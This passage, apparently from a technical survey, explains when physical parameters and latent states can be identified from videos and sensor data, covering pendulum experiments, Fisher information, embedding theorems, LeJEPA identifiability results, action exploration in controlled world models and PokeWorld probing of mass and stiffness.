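| Overdamped | 4 and 5 | Three | No | 2.63 and 4.04 |
| Overdamped | 4 and 5 | Three | Yes | 3.97 and 4.97 |

The two critically damped sets contain equal amounts of footage. In the set without coverage, one pendulum started at rest, another started with a gentle push towards the centre, and the third mirrored the second. The first two stayed on one side of the centre and the third stayed on the other, so the footage shows no position at three velocities. In the successful set, all three started from the same side with pushes of clearly different strengths.

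### Why long undamped clips still worked

An undamped pendulum repeats the same swing forever, so it passes each position at only two velocities, equal and opposite, and no single clip has coverage. This leaves room for a rival explanation. If the displacement is cos 2t, the true γ₀ is 4, but the distortion 2z² − 1 turns this motion into cos 4t, which satisfies the equation exactly with a coefficient of 16. Even so, the trained networks estimated γ₀ at 4.00 from clips of 2.5π seconds, compared with between 4.5 and 5.2 from clips of 0.5π seconds.

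Wang and colleagues attribute this to their software fitting sampled frames, with differences between neighbouring frames in place of derivatives. They prove that if the network's output is a sampled sinusoid and the samples cover enough of the swing, the fit has a single exact solution. That solution has zero damping and a γ₀ slightly below the true one. At 20 frames per second, this γ₀ would be 3.997. Many other coefficients fit almost as well on a short clip, but not on a longer one.

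This explains why the coefficients settle once the network has found an undistorted coordinate, but not why the network found that coordinate. Samples of cos 4t also fit exactly, with a coefficient near 16, so the correct answer came partly from the training procedure, which must have favoured the simpler encoding. This may be because both coefficients started at 1, which is closer to 4 than to 16, or because the network learns displacement more easily than its square.

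### Real pendulums

Wang and colleagues also tested the method on videos of real pendulums with strings of 0.45, 0.90 and 1.50 metres, filmed by a fixed camera against a clean background. For small swings, γ₀ is gravitational acceleration divided by the string's length, so an estimate of γ₀ gives an estimate of the length. The method's length estimates, averaged over five clips, were 0.50, 0.97 and 1.60 metres. Its errors were smaller than those of three earlier methods, one of which estimated about 1.01 metres for every string.

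The average length estimates for all three strings are 7 to 11% too high, but the estimates for each string varied by 1% or less, so more clips of the same kind would not remove the error. The linear equation may be the cause. A real pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than the equation predicts, which would make the string appear longer.

A harder test used a phone swinging near the rim of a bicycle wheel, with clutter in the background. After cropping the video, Wang and colleagues estimated γ₀ at 9.00, compared with 8.26 from the measured mass and geometry. The spread over five training runs was 0.009, far less than the error.

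The theorem also requires the network's output to depend on position alone. In simulated videos, static clutter and a shaking camera had little effect on accuracy, but objects bouncing around the scene raised the error sharply. With the fastest-changing clutter, the average estimate of γ₀ was 3.43 instead of 4.00, and the estimated damping was negative. The theory so far covers only one-dimensional linear motion with no varying external force, so it does not yet apply to a robot pushing objects.

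### How much does a longer recording help against noise?

Fisher information measures how strongly the probabilities of the data respond to a small change in a parameter. Its reciprocal is the smallest variance any unbiased estimator can achieve. A gliding object is a simple example of how Fisher information grows with the length of the observation window.

Suppose an object's speed decays as v = v₀e^(−dt), where d is the drag, the same kind of rate as in PokeWorld. Then

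log v = log v₀ − dt

which is a straight line with slope −d. A camera takes n frames per second for T seconds, and each frame gives the log speed with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation s. If the starting speed is unknown, the information about d is the sum of the squared distances of the frame times from their average, divided by s². For more than a few frames this is about nT³/(12s²), so the smallest possible variance is

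12s² / (nT³)

Doubling the observation window cuts the variance of the drag estimate about eightfold, because twice as many frames halve it and spreading them over twice the time cuts it by a further factor of four. At ten frames per second with 10% errors in speed, one second of gliding gives the drag to within about 0.11 per second, two seconds to within 0.04, and four seconds to within 0.014.

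This can't continue for long, because a constant error in log speed means that the error in speed shrinks in proportion to the speed. A real camera has some minimum error in metres per second, which eventually exceeds the object's speed. If the error in speed is constant instead, the information each measurement gives about drag depends on how much the speed responds to a change in drag, which is t v₀e^(−dt) in size. This response grows at first, peaks at t = 1/d and then dies away. If the drag is 0.5 per second and the starting speed is known, the first two seconds of film provide 32% of the information that an endless film would. The first four provide 76% and the first eight provide 99%, by which time the object has less than 2% of its starting speed.

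Some methods waste part of the available information. To estimate acceleration, Wang and colleagues subtract neighbouring positions and divide by the square of the time between frames. At 20 frames per second, a one-millimetre error in each position produces an error of about one metre per second squared in the acceleration. Doubling the frame rate quadruples that error, while lowering it makes the differences less accurate approximations of derivatives. Their bound on the total error also includes a noise term that more frames do not reduce.

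### Sloppy combinations

With several unknown parameters, Fisher information becomes a matrix. Each eigenvector is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how much information the data contain about that combination. The eigenvalue is zero for a parameter change that has no effect on the data, such as scaling m and c together while the block coasts. Often an eigenvalue is tiny but not zero. Systems biologists call a model sloppy if its eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, so that the data determine some combinations precisely and others hardly at all.

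In the earlier example, an instrument records only the sum of two coasting blocks' speeds, and each block starts at 1 metre per second. If both decay rates rise from 0.35 to 0.40 per second, the recorded sum changes by up to 0.098 metres per second. If instead one rate rises to 0.40 and the other falls to 0.30, the sum changes by at most about 0.011. The difference between the rates is therefore much harder to estimate than their average, although perfect data would determine both. Detecting the second change as reliably as the first would take roughly 50 times as many recordings.

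A model can therefore predict well even when its estimate of a sloppy combination is far off. More data will eventually correct the estimate, but a new experiment may correct it much sooner. For example, recording one block's speed on its own would immediately separate the two rates.

The same problem affects the oscillator. Wang and colleagues prove an error bound whose denominator contains the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the network's positions and velocities. On a short clip, the velocity may be nearly proportional to the position, which makes that eigenvalue small and the possible error large. In the example where the displacement is e^(−2t), the velocity is always −2 times the position, so even an observer who knew the true displacement could conclude only that γ₀ = 2γ₁ − 4.

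### How many readings do r parameters need?

If the measurements are exact, a general theorem limits how many are necessary. Sontag (2002), in *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification*, considers differential equations with r unknown parameters. Each experiment consists of choosing an input, running the system from its starting state, and taking a measurement at the end, so measuring at several times counts as several experiments. If everything depends analytically on the parameters and the experiments, 2r + 1 randomly chosen experiments will, with probability 1, distinguish every pair of parameter vectors that any such experiment could distinguish.

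The bound of 2r + 1 experiments comes from counting dimensions. A pair of rival parameter vectors has 2r coordinates, and requiring both vectors to give the same result in one experiment typically removes one dimension from the set of surviving pairs. After 2r experiments some isolated pairs might remain, and one more experiment eliminates them. Sontag constructs systems for which no set of 2r experiments is enough, so the general bound can't be lower. For most parameter values, r well-chosen experiments are enough to rule out rivals close to the true value.

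One of Sontag's examples models a cell that produces an enzyme and its messenger RNA. The unknowns are three constants and the two starting amounts, and the instrument measures only the RNA. Since r is 5, measurements at 11 random times give all the information that the RNA level can provide. That may not be enough to determine all five unknowns, because some different parameter vectors all keep the RNA level constant at 1. If the experimenter can add a substance that neutralises the enzyme, every pair of parameter vectors becomes distinguishable, and 11 random combinations of dose and time are enough to find all five unknowns.

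For the block, five random readings during a known push from rest would determine both m and c.

The theorem fails without the analytic assumption. Sontag's counterexample can be pictured as a hidden wall at an unknown distance, where each experiment pushes a rod forward by a chosen amount and the response is exactly zero unless the rod reaches the wall. For any two wall positions, some push would distinguish them, but no finite set of pushes can distinguish between positions beyond the longest push. The problem is again missing contact, so the count does not apply directly to tasks in which touching an object reveals its properties.

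The other strong assumption is that measurements are exact. *Dynamic models with p parameters are identified by 2p+1 random features* (2026) reaches the same count, 2p+1, for systems with noise, using random features instead of experiments. Even then, two explanations that can be distinguished in principle may be hard to distinguish with limited data.

### How many readings does a hidden state need?

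Inferring the latent state can also take several readings, because one reading is often not enough to predict the next. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) gives the example of a point that turns around a centre by a fixed angle θ at each step, while an instrument records only its horizontal coordinate. The reading can be the same whether the point is above or below the centre, but the next reading will differ. Two successive readings determine the full position, as long as sin θ is not zero. In an experiment, using a window of eight readings cut the error of forecasts sixteen steps ahead from 0.778 to 0.056.

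Floris Takens proved the general result in 1981. *Takens' embedding theorem with a continuous observable* (2015) states it for a system whose states form a compact, smooth space of dimension d and whose law of motion is smooth and reversible. For generic choices of the law and the measured quantity, 2d + 1 successive readings of that one quantity determine the whole state, including the variables that the instrument misses. Fewer readings are often enough, as in the turning-point example, where d is 2 and the formula gives five readings, but two are sufficient.

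"Generic" means that exceptions are rare among all possible systems, but any particular system may be one. A coasting block is an exception if we treat its mass m and friction c as states that never change. The block then has three states, so the count would suggest that seven readings are enough, but we could not separate m from c with any number of readings.

Noise also limits Takens' theorem. *Numerical Model Construction with Closed Observables* (2015) notes that the original version requires readings without error and a law of motion without randomness, though later versions relax these conditions. *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) points out that distant states may produce similar readings, so a small error in the readings can become an arbitrarily large error in the state. In the example of the rotating point, recovering the vertical coordinate involves dividing by sin θ, where θ is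 the angle the point turns per step. If the point turns by 90 degrees per step, an error of 0.01 in each reading gives an error of 0.01 in the vertical coordinate. If it turns by one degree per step, the typical error is about 0.8, and waiting longer between the two readings would reduce it.

### Systems that need exponentially many samples

Noise can make a recording impractically long even when the system is linear and the instrument measures every state variable. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, prove this for a class of systems that includes chains, in which each variable influences only the next one along. In their example, random disturbances enter only at the two ends, and each variable responds weakly to its neighbour:

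xᵢ(t+1) = ρ xᵢ(t) + ρ xᵢ₊₁(t), with ρ below 0.5

With ρ = 0.25, each variable in the middle of the chain varies at most a third as much as the neighbour that drives it. In a chain of ten variables, the disturbance at the tenth shrinks more than 6,000-fold by the time it reaches the second. To learn how the second variable affects the first, an experimenter must detect that tiny movement despite the first variable's own, much larger disturbance.

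Tsiamis and Pappas show that for the worst systems in this class, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 4ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. The bound for 15 variables is about a million times the bound for 5. The bound holds for every learning algorithm. These systems are controllable by a reasonable margin, so they meet the usual structural requirement for identification. Without such a margin, no finite number of samples is enough for the whole class.

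Stronger inputs can compensate, but in a long chain they may have to be exponentially strong. Acting on the system in more places helps more. Tsiamis and Pappas prove that the number of samples grows only polynomially with n if inputs or disturbances reach every state variable directly and with enough strength. In their simulations, driving every second variable reduced the growth from apparently exponential to polynomial. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) shows that learning to control systems with fewer inputs than state variables can also require exponentially many samples, so an agent that learns only how to act, without estimating the parameters, does not always avoid the problem.

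## When does prediction from images recover the true state and the effects of actions?

Most of the results so far assume that an instrument measures the state, or something that depends on it in a known way. A camera instead records thousands of pixels, which depend on the state through an unknown nonlinear function. Slope coverage dealt with an unknown distortion of one variable, but a robot's camera shows many variables at once. A world model trained on the camera's images has to learn both what the state variables are and how they change.

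### The same images from different variables

Suppose two independent latent variables each follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. A plot of one against the other is a round cloud of points. We then rotate each point about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. Points at distance 0.5 make a quarter turn, so (0.5, 0) moves to (0, 0.5), and points at distance 1 make a half turn, so (1, 0) moves to (−1, 0).

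Each ring of the cloud rotates onto itself, so the cloud looks the same as before. The new coordinates are again two independent Gaussians, but each one mixes the original variables. An encoder that computes these coordinates fits a set of unordered photographs just as well as one that computes the original variables.

*Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that this ambiguity arises in general when an unknown nonlinear function mixes independent variables. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proved a similar result for methods that try to separate the factors behind images without labels, so these methods need further assumptions about the data or the model.

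The order of frames in a video supplies some of the missing structure by showing which states follow one another. If the true state moves in small steps, the twisted coordinates move more erratically, because the twist rotates nearby states by different angles when their distances from the centre differ slightly. A method that looks for smooth or predictable coordinates could therefore rule out the twist.

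### Predicting embeddings

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, learns predictable coordinates. Its encoder turns each image into a vector, called an embedding, and training reduces the distance between the predicted and actual embeddings of the next image. The model therefore doesn't have to predict every pixel, including details that don't matter for the task.

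This training has a useless solution, called collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding and every prediction is perfect. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, prevents collapse with a penalty that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution whose components are independent and have variance 1. Identical embeddings have zero variance, so they are penalized.

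A model that avoids collapse may still use arbitrary coordinates. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if an encoder and predictor make no errors, any invertible linear transformation of the embedding also gives no errors once the predictor is adjusted to match. The Gaussian constraint rules out stretching but allows rotations, because rotating a round Gaussian distribution leaves it unchanged.

### Why nonlinear distortions are less predictable

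Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that in certain worlds a rotation is the only ambiguity left. They assume that the latent variables evolve independently of one another, that their distribution stays the same over time, and that each variable's next value is a function of its current value plus independent noise. The main theorem adds that the variables are Gaussian and that each one follows the rule

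z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here z′ is the next value of z, η is new Gaussian noise with variance 1, and ρ is the correlation between successive values, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. The encoder has one output for each latent variable.

LeJEPA minimizes the average squared distance between the embeddings of successive images. The constraint fixes each output's variance at 1, so this is the same as making the successive values of each output as highly correlated as possible. If an output equals a latent variable, the correlation is ρ. If it is proportional to z² − 1, the expected next value is

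E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1)

and the correlation drops to ρ².

The functions z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z are the first three non-constant Hermite polynomials. Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian, and any function of z with finite variance is a weighted sum of them. The Hermite polynomial of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ between successive steps, and different degrees remain uncorrelated across steps. The correlation for any output is therefore an average of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, weighted by the share of the output's variance at each degree.

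If ρ is 0.9, a linear output has a correlation of 0.9. An output with half its variance in the linear term and half in the cubic term has a correlation of (0.9 + 0.729)/2, or about 0.81. Every nonlinear component lowers the correlation, so only linear outputs reach the maximum. Since the outputs must also be uncorrelated with one another, the embedding must be the true latent variables, rotated and possibly reflected. The proof extends to any number of variables, and Klindt and colleagues checked it in Lean, taking some standard background results as axioms.

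A rotation is harmless for many kinds of planning. If a plan's score depends only on distances, such as the distance to a goal, the score is the same in the rotated coordinates, so the same actions are optimal.

### How far does the guarantee extend?

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds that satisfy their three general assumptions, only those with Gaussian latent variables guarantee that every optimal embedding is linear. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a variable is not a straight line, but it always rises or always falls as the variable increases, so the order of the values can still be recovered.

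The converse does not cover latent variables with a different geometry. For example, the angle of an arm joint that can turn all the way round lies on a circle, and a camera's viewing direction lies on a sphere. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) finds that the Gaussian's special status does not extend to all such spaces, and that forcing embeddings into an incompatible shape can distort them. It recommends choosing a target distribution that fits the geometry, if the geometry is known.

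Many physical systems are not Gaussian either. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *Identifiability Without Gaussianity*, a paper from the company ARYA Labs, point out that the rule in the theorem always pulls a variable back towards its average, while a projectile doesn't return to its launch point. They calculated how much a Gaussian embedding would distort seven simulated systems, using R², the share of variance that a linear fit explains, where 1 means perfect recovery. R² was about 0.90 for the smooth systems and 0.99 for the chaotic ones, so non-Gaussian variables alone may reduce accuracy fairly little at a single moment. They are more concerned about the error building up over long forecasts. Their remedy builds in the governing equations, so it doesn't help when a model has to learn them.

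Training also never reaches the exact optimum. Write δ for the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum and ε for the distance between the embedding's covariance matrix and the ideal one. Klindt and colleagues prove that some rotation of the true state lies within a mean squared distance of

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

of the embedding. Suppose a state has two variables, δ is 0.018 and ε is zero. The bound is 0.11 if ρ is 0.9, compared with a total variance of 2. If ρ is 0.99, it is 1.74, which guarantees very little. As ρ approaches 1, the linear and nonlinear outputs become almost equally predictable, so the same shortfall in training permits much more distortion.

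### Recovery in simulations

In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, LeJEPA undid several kinds of nonlinear scrambling, including the twist described above. R² stayed above 0.999 for states with up to 2,048 variables. With 4,096 variables it fell to 0.663, but training on batches of 1,024 examples instead of 256 restored it to 0.9994. R² had fallen because the smaller batches contained too few examples to estimate the distribution accurately.

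Klindt and colleagues also trained encoders on images of Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.99. High correlation did not hurt here, presumably because training also came closer to the optimum.

They then used images from the same arm controlled by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. With frames eight steps apart, linear readouts recovered the two angles with an R² of 0.80 and 0.78, but the angles explained only half of the variance in the embedding. With consecutive frames, the readout for the second angle was no better than a constant guess. The data violated several assumptions, since the angles were not Gaussian, they changed at different rates, and the policy visited only a small part of the possible states. Klindt and colleagues therefore suggest collecting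 data with exploration that resembles a random walk.

The more accurate encoder was also better for planning. Klindt and colleagues planned by drawing a straight line in the embedding from a start image to a goal image. The encoder trained on Gaussian data gave paths about as short as those planned with the true angles, while the encoder trained on the policy's data gave longer ones.

In practice, the number of latent variables is also unknown, and the theorem covers only encoders with exactly as many outputs as there are latent variables. In a test with eight true variables, an encoder with fewer than eight outputs kept only as many directions as it had outputs, and using more than eight brought no improvement. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that practical embeddings have far more dimensions than the world has latent variables, and that the Gaussian constraint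 then does not determine which dimensions carry the state.

### Separating the individual variables

After a rotation, each output may mix several physical variables. This doesn't affect a planner that compares distances, but it makes it harder for someone to inspect or change one variable alone. If an output mixes the position of a cup with that of a knife, changing that output moves both.

Every rotation of the embeddings gives the same Gaussian, so we can't tell from their distribution which rotation is right. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses information about which pixels each output affects. Suppose the cup's position affects 100 pixels and the knife's position affects 100 others. Two outputs that each match one of the true positions have 200 connections to pixels in total, while two outputs that each mix both positions have 400, because each affects all 200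 pixels. DSReg searches for the rotation with the sparsest connections, without changing the trained encoder.

Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers all the variables, up to sign and order, if no two affect exactly the same set of pixels. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another, as when the lighting affects the whole image. The proof also requires that effects on a pixel do not systematically cancel, and that the encoder has already recovered the state up to a linear transformation.

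In experiments on rendered images, DSReg came as close to the true variables as a rotation fitted with the correct labels. When two variables affected exactly the same pixels, it recovered them jointly but failed to separate them. It could not find an object's mass from single frames, because mass affects no pixel. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

### What changes when the model must predict the effects of actions?

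Recovering the state doesn't tell a planner what an action will do. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend the theorem to systems of the form

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B a(t) + noise

Here z is a vector of Gaussian latent variables, a is the vector of actions, A describes how the state evolves by itself, and B describes the effect of the actions. The behaviour policy, the rule that chose the actions during data collection, may depend on the state. The model receives images and actions, and predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and action. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model recovers the state and the effects of actions, up to one common rotation, if two margins are positive.

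The encoder's representation margin is the smallest predictable share of variance among the state variables minus the square of the largest. Suppose the state has two uncorrelated variables of variance 1, and the current state and action predict 60% of the variance in the next value of one and 50% in the other. By the Hermite argument, at most 0.6², or 36%, of the variance of any purely nonlinear feature is predictable. Both state variables are more predictable than that, so an optimal encoder uses them. The margin is 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14.

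If only 30% of the second variable's variance is predictable, the margin is −0.06. Some nonlinear feature of the first variable might then be more predictable than the second variable and replace it in the embedding. The Gaussian constraint excludes many such features, so this may not happen.

The transition margin measures conditional action excitation, which is how much actions still vary once the current state is known. With several action channels, the margin is the variance in the direction where the actions vary least. If the margin is positive, every action has some chance of occurring in every state, and the optimal predictor is correct for all of them.

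Making the embedding more Gaussian does not help with this second problem. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* points out that the Gaussian constraint depends only on the distribution of embeddings, not on the predictor. In one experiment, the error of eight-step forecasts stayed between 0.78 and 0.85 when the weight of a similar penalty was increased a hundredfold.

### When the state determines the action

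Suppose the policy always sets a = Kz, where K is a fixed matrix. The law of motion becomes

z(t+1) = (A + BK) z(t) + noise

The data therefore determine only the combined matrix A + BK. With one state variable, one action and K = 0.3, a system with A = 0.5 and B = 1 gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A system with A = 0.2 and B = 2 gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The two make the same predictions for all the data the policy can produce, but they disagree about any other action. Starting from z = 1, they predict these average next states:

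| Action | A = 0.5, B = 1 | A = 0.2, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, as the policy chooses | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

More data from the same policy would not help, because the actions never vary independently of the state. They may vary a great deal, since noise keeps moving the state and the actions follow it. They might even pass the open-loop test of persistent excitation, which depends only on the inputs.

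The same problem can arise in driving. If every driver in the recordings brakes at red lights and nowhere else, a model could attribute the slowing to the brake or to the light. It would predict the recordings equally well either way, but only the first explanation correctly predicts that a car won't slow at a red light if its driver doesn't brake.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Some exploration removes the ambiguity in principle. Let the policy now choose a = 0.3z + σe, where e is random with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of the state. The predictions of the two systems differ by

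(0.5z + a) − (0.2z + 2a) = 0.3z − a = −σe

The mean squared difference on the training data is therefore σ². If σ is 0.1, mistaking one system for the other adds only 0.01 to the training error. If a planner considers actions that vary more widely around the policy's usual choice, with a variance of 1, the mean squared difference becomes 1, 100 times larger.

The general proof works in the same way. Start from the correct predictor and add an error D(a − ā), where ā is the policy's average action in the current state. On the training data, a − ā has variance σ², so the added error is D²σ² on average. For counterfactual actions, meaning actions other than those the policy would take, the average error is D² if they vary around ā with variance 1. Dividing one by the other gives the factor

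1/σ²

With several action channels, σ² is the variance in the least explored direction. A robot that moves one motor freely but rarely varies another could therefore have a very inaccurate model of the second motor's effects, and this would barely raise its average prediction error.

The factor describes an error a model could have. A trained model may do better, but a low training error is not enough to rule that error out. At σ = 0 the factor is infinite, and only A + BK is recoverable.

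More data can compensate for weak exploration as long as σ is above zero. In ordinary regression with a known state, the variance of the estimate of B is proportional to 1/(nσ²), where n is the number of recorded steps. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, estimating B equally well therefore requires 100 times as many steps.

### Tests of prediction and planning

Zhang and colleagues tested both margins in simulations with two latent variables, two action channels and four ways of scrambling the state into observations. They trained each model on 100,000 single steps and repeated every setting five times.

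In a test of the representation margin, actions were chosen at random and the predictability of the weaker latent variable was varied. As that variable became more predictable, errors in the inferred state and transitions fell smoothly, with no jump where the margin crosses zero. This suggests that a positive margin, though sufficient for recovery, is not necessary.

They then varied σ from 0 to 1 while keeping the overall spread of the actions the same. At σ = 0, the model was accurate on the policy's own actions but made large errors on others, and it could not separate A from B. Both problems shrank as σ increased. The error in the state stayed low throughout, so the failures did not come from the encoder. Keeping the state's distribution fixed required slightly more noise at higher σ, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled, but the extra noise would, if anything, have made prediction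 harder.

For the planning test, Zhang and colleagues gave the model 210 candidate plans, each repeating one action for six steps. The model chose the plan whose predicted end point was closest to a goal, and the researchers measured where that plan actually led. Every goal was reachable by one of the candidates, so a perfect model would have made no errors. At low σ, plans often ended far from where the model predicted. The average distance from the goal fell sharply as σ increased and was almost zero at the highest levels.

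Varied actions do not help if the training method lets a model ignore them. In one version of *UWM-JEPA* (2026), the network that produced the training targets had already processed the future observations, and the predictor could match its output without using the action. The action-dependent part of the learned dynamics shrank to about 3% of the size of the rest. Training on counterfactual targets restored the model's sensitivity to actions.

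### Nonlinear dynamics

Other theorems drop the assumption of linear dynamics but require different kinds of variation. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove that a JEPA can recover each latent variable separately, up to the order of the variables and an invertible transformation of each, if the actions change the dynamics in enough different ways. This requires 2d + 1 suitable actions for d latent variables, or seven for a state with three variables.

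The condition is demanding. If the noise is Gaussian, it holds only if actions change the variance of the outcome as well as its mean. This is because the condition compares both the first and second derivatives of the log-probabilities, and the second derivatives depend only on the variance. A push that moves an object further without changing how random its motion is would not be enough.

*Identifying Latent State Transitions in Non-Linear Dynamical Systems* (Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues, 2025) relies on disturbances instead of actions. It proves that a model can recover nonlinear dynamics if the distribution of the disturbances varies enough, for example between recordings made in different wind conditions.

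### What if one image does not contain the whole state?

All of these theorems assume that each observation determines the full latent state. This assumption fails in many ordinary scenes. For example, a sharp photograph of a swinging pendulum does not show which way it is moving. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no encoder, however large, can recover from one such frame a velocity that the position doesn't determine. The best prediction from that frame averages over all the velocities the pendulum might have.

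They also examined released models from LeWorldModel, which applies LeJEPA's approach to control. On four benchmarks, linear readouts recovered position with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98, but recovered velocity no better than chance. Readouts from three successive embeddings also failed to recover velocity. The single-frame argument does not explain this second failure, since successive positions contain information about velocity. Part of the reason may be that heavy damping or rapidly changing forces leave little steady motion to measure in some benchmarks.

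A short window of frames can be enough to infer velocity. *Frozen in a Frame* adds a second vector to the embedding, computed from the differences between successive frames, and trains the model to predict both. In a task where a simulated pendulum had to reach a goal and stop there, this model ended 55% closer to the goal than one that used only the current frame.

Mass is harder to recover because no frame shows it, so the map from state to image is not invertible. Mass also violates two assumptions of the controlled theorem. It is constant during an episode, and it scales the effect of a force by 1/m, so the matrix B differs between objects.

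Even if some observation showed the mass, the argument about nonlinear distortions would fail because the mass is constant. A constant has ρ = 1, so the correlation ρᵈ is 1 for every degree d. The mass, its cube and every other function of it are perfectly predictable, so training does not favor the linear version. In the theorem for controlled systems, the largest predictable share becomes 1, so the representation margin can't be positive.

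### Can a window replace the image?

One response is to treat a whole window of images and actions as a single observation. *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science* (Yao, Muller and Locatello, 2024) does this for fixed parameters such as mass, with a complete trajectory as the observation and the parameters as the latent variables. The requirement that different parameters produce different trajectories is then exactly structural identifiability.

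If the form of the equations is known, the parameters can be recovered by finding the values whose simulated trajectory matches the recorded one. The slope coverage result depends on similar knowledge, because the unknown constants are coefficients of a known type of equation. If the equations are unknown, Yao and colleagues conclude from Locatello's earlier theorem that the parameters are in general not identifiable, even when each trajectory could have come from only one set of parameters. For example, an encoder could output two numbers that each mix mass and friction, and still keep all the information about both.

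Pairs of recordings that share some hidden parameters can help separate those parameters from the others. Suppose two blocks have the same mass but different friction. Yao and colleagues prove that an encoder can isolate the mass, up to an invertible transformation, if one part of its output must be the same for both recordings and its full output retains enough information to reconstruct each trajectory. Two windows from the same episode might provide pairs without labels, but they share every hidden parameter, so the encoder could still mix mass with friction.

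The windows must also contain the relevant information, such as a contact that reveals the mass. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) reports that readouts of stiffness from the raw images and their histories were right about 33% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common answer, while the objects' shapes were easy to recover. Even readouts from the simulator's own mechanical state were unreliable. The actions and the short recordings had not revealed the stiffness, so a better encoder would not have helped.

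If consecutive eight-frame windows overlap by seven frames, an encoder could store details of the shared frames, including old noise, and predict them perfectly without learning anything about the dynamics. Windows that do not overlap would avoid this shortcut, but they would still contain past disturbances as well as the current state. The LeJEPA theorem assumes that an observation depends only on the current state. A theorem for windows would have to show that training discards the disturbances and keeps the parameters.

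Such a theorem would also have to allow for windows that leave the mass uncertain. Suppose a push of 2 newtons is about to move a resting block that is equally likely to be the light or the heavy one from the oiled table. A model trained to minimise squared error with a single prediction will predict an initial acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, which is halfway between the blocks' true accelerations and wrong for both. *UWM-JEPA* instead uses a latent state that can represent several possible hidden states at once, and carries that uncertainty forward through its predictions.

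## Do trained world models keep the hidden parameters their data reveal?

No theorem yet guarantees that a model trained on images will recover an object's mass when no frame shows it, so researchers have to test trained models. A model can fail for several reasons. The recordings may not reveal the mass, or may reveal it in a form that is hard to extract. The model may discard the information, or store it where a simple probe can't find it. The mass may also be easy to read from the model's internal vector but not affect its forecasts.

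Separating these causes requires four measurements. Structural identifiability describes what perfect observations would determine. A supervised estimator, a network trained with the true masses as labels, shows how well the masses can be estimated from the actual recordings. Readout shows how well a simple probe recovers the masses from the frozen world model. Forecast dependence compares how much the model's predictions change with mass to how much the real outcomes do.

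In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues made the last three measurements in PokeWorld, the simulated arena where a finger pushes identical-looking objects.

### The PokeWorld experiment

Each PokeWorld episode gives the object a new mass m, drag γ and contact stiffness k. When the finger presses a distance d into the object, the object pushes back with a force of kd^(3/2), apart from some light damping. Away from the walls, the object's velocity v obeys

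m v′ = contact force − γ m v

Drag is friction per unit of mass, so it can be inferred from an object's glide, but the mass itself can be inferred only from contact. Stiffness sets the height and duration of the force peak during contact but hardly affects the motion afterwards.

At each 0.05-second step, the simulator records a small greyscale image, the finger's position and velocity, and touch readings, including the peak force. Tan and colleagues trained their models on 4,000 episodes of 64 steps, in which the finger chases the object, strikes it and retreats, or drifts at random. The models are JEPAs with the same Gaussian penalty as LeJEPA. They share the same data and basic design but differ in which sensor readings they receive and which they must predict.

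Every world model receives the finger's commanded forces among its inputs and predicts embeddings of future observations. The researchers fitted a linear probe to each frozen world model at the end of windows of 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds. For comparison, they trained a recurrent network to estimate each parameter directly from the same windows. The table gives R² for windows that include contact, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

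| Sensors received | Sensors predicted | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | Touch, finger motion | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Supervised estimator with all sensors | – | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

When a model received touch readings but did not have to predict them, the stiffness readout stayed at chance, even with a nonlinear probe. The readout reached 0.43 when a model had to predict touch without receiving it, and 0.50 when a model both received and predicted it.

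### Why the target matters more than the input

A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average outcome given its inputs, so inferring a hidden parameter lowers its error only if the parameter changes that average. Suppose an object is equally likely to be soft or stiff. After an impact, the two versions end up 0.002 units apart, but their peak forces are 2 and 6. A model that ignores stiffness predicts the midpoint in both cases, so its squared error is 0.000001 for position and 4 for peak force. Inferring the stiffness would therefore barely reduce the error in training on position, but would reduce it a lot in training on touch data such as peak force.

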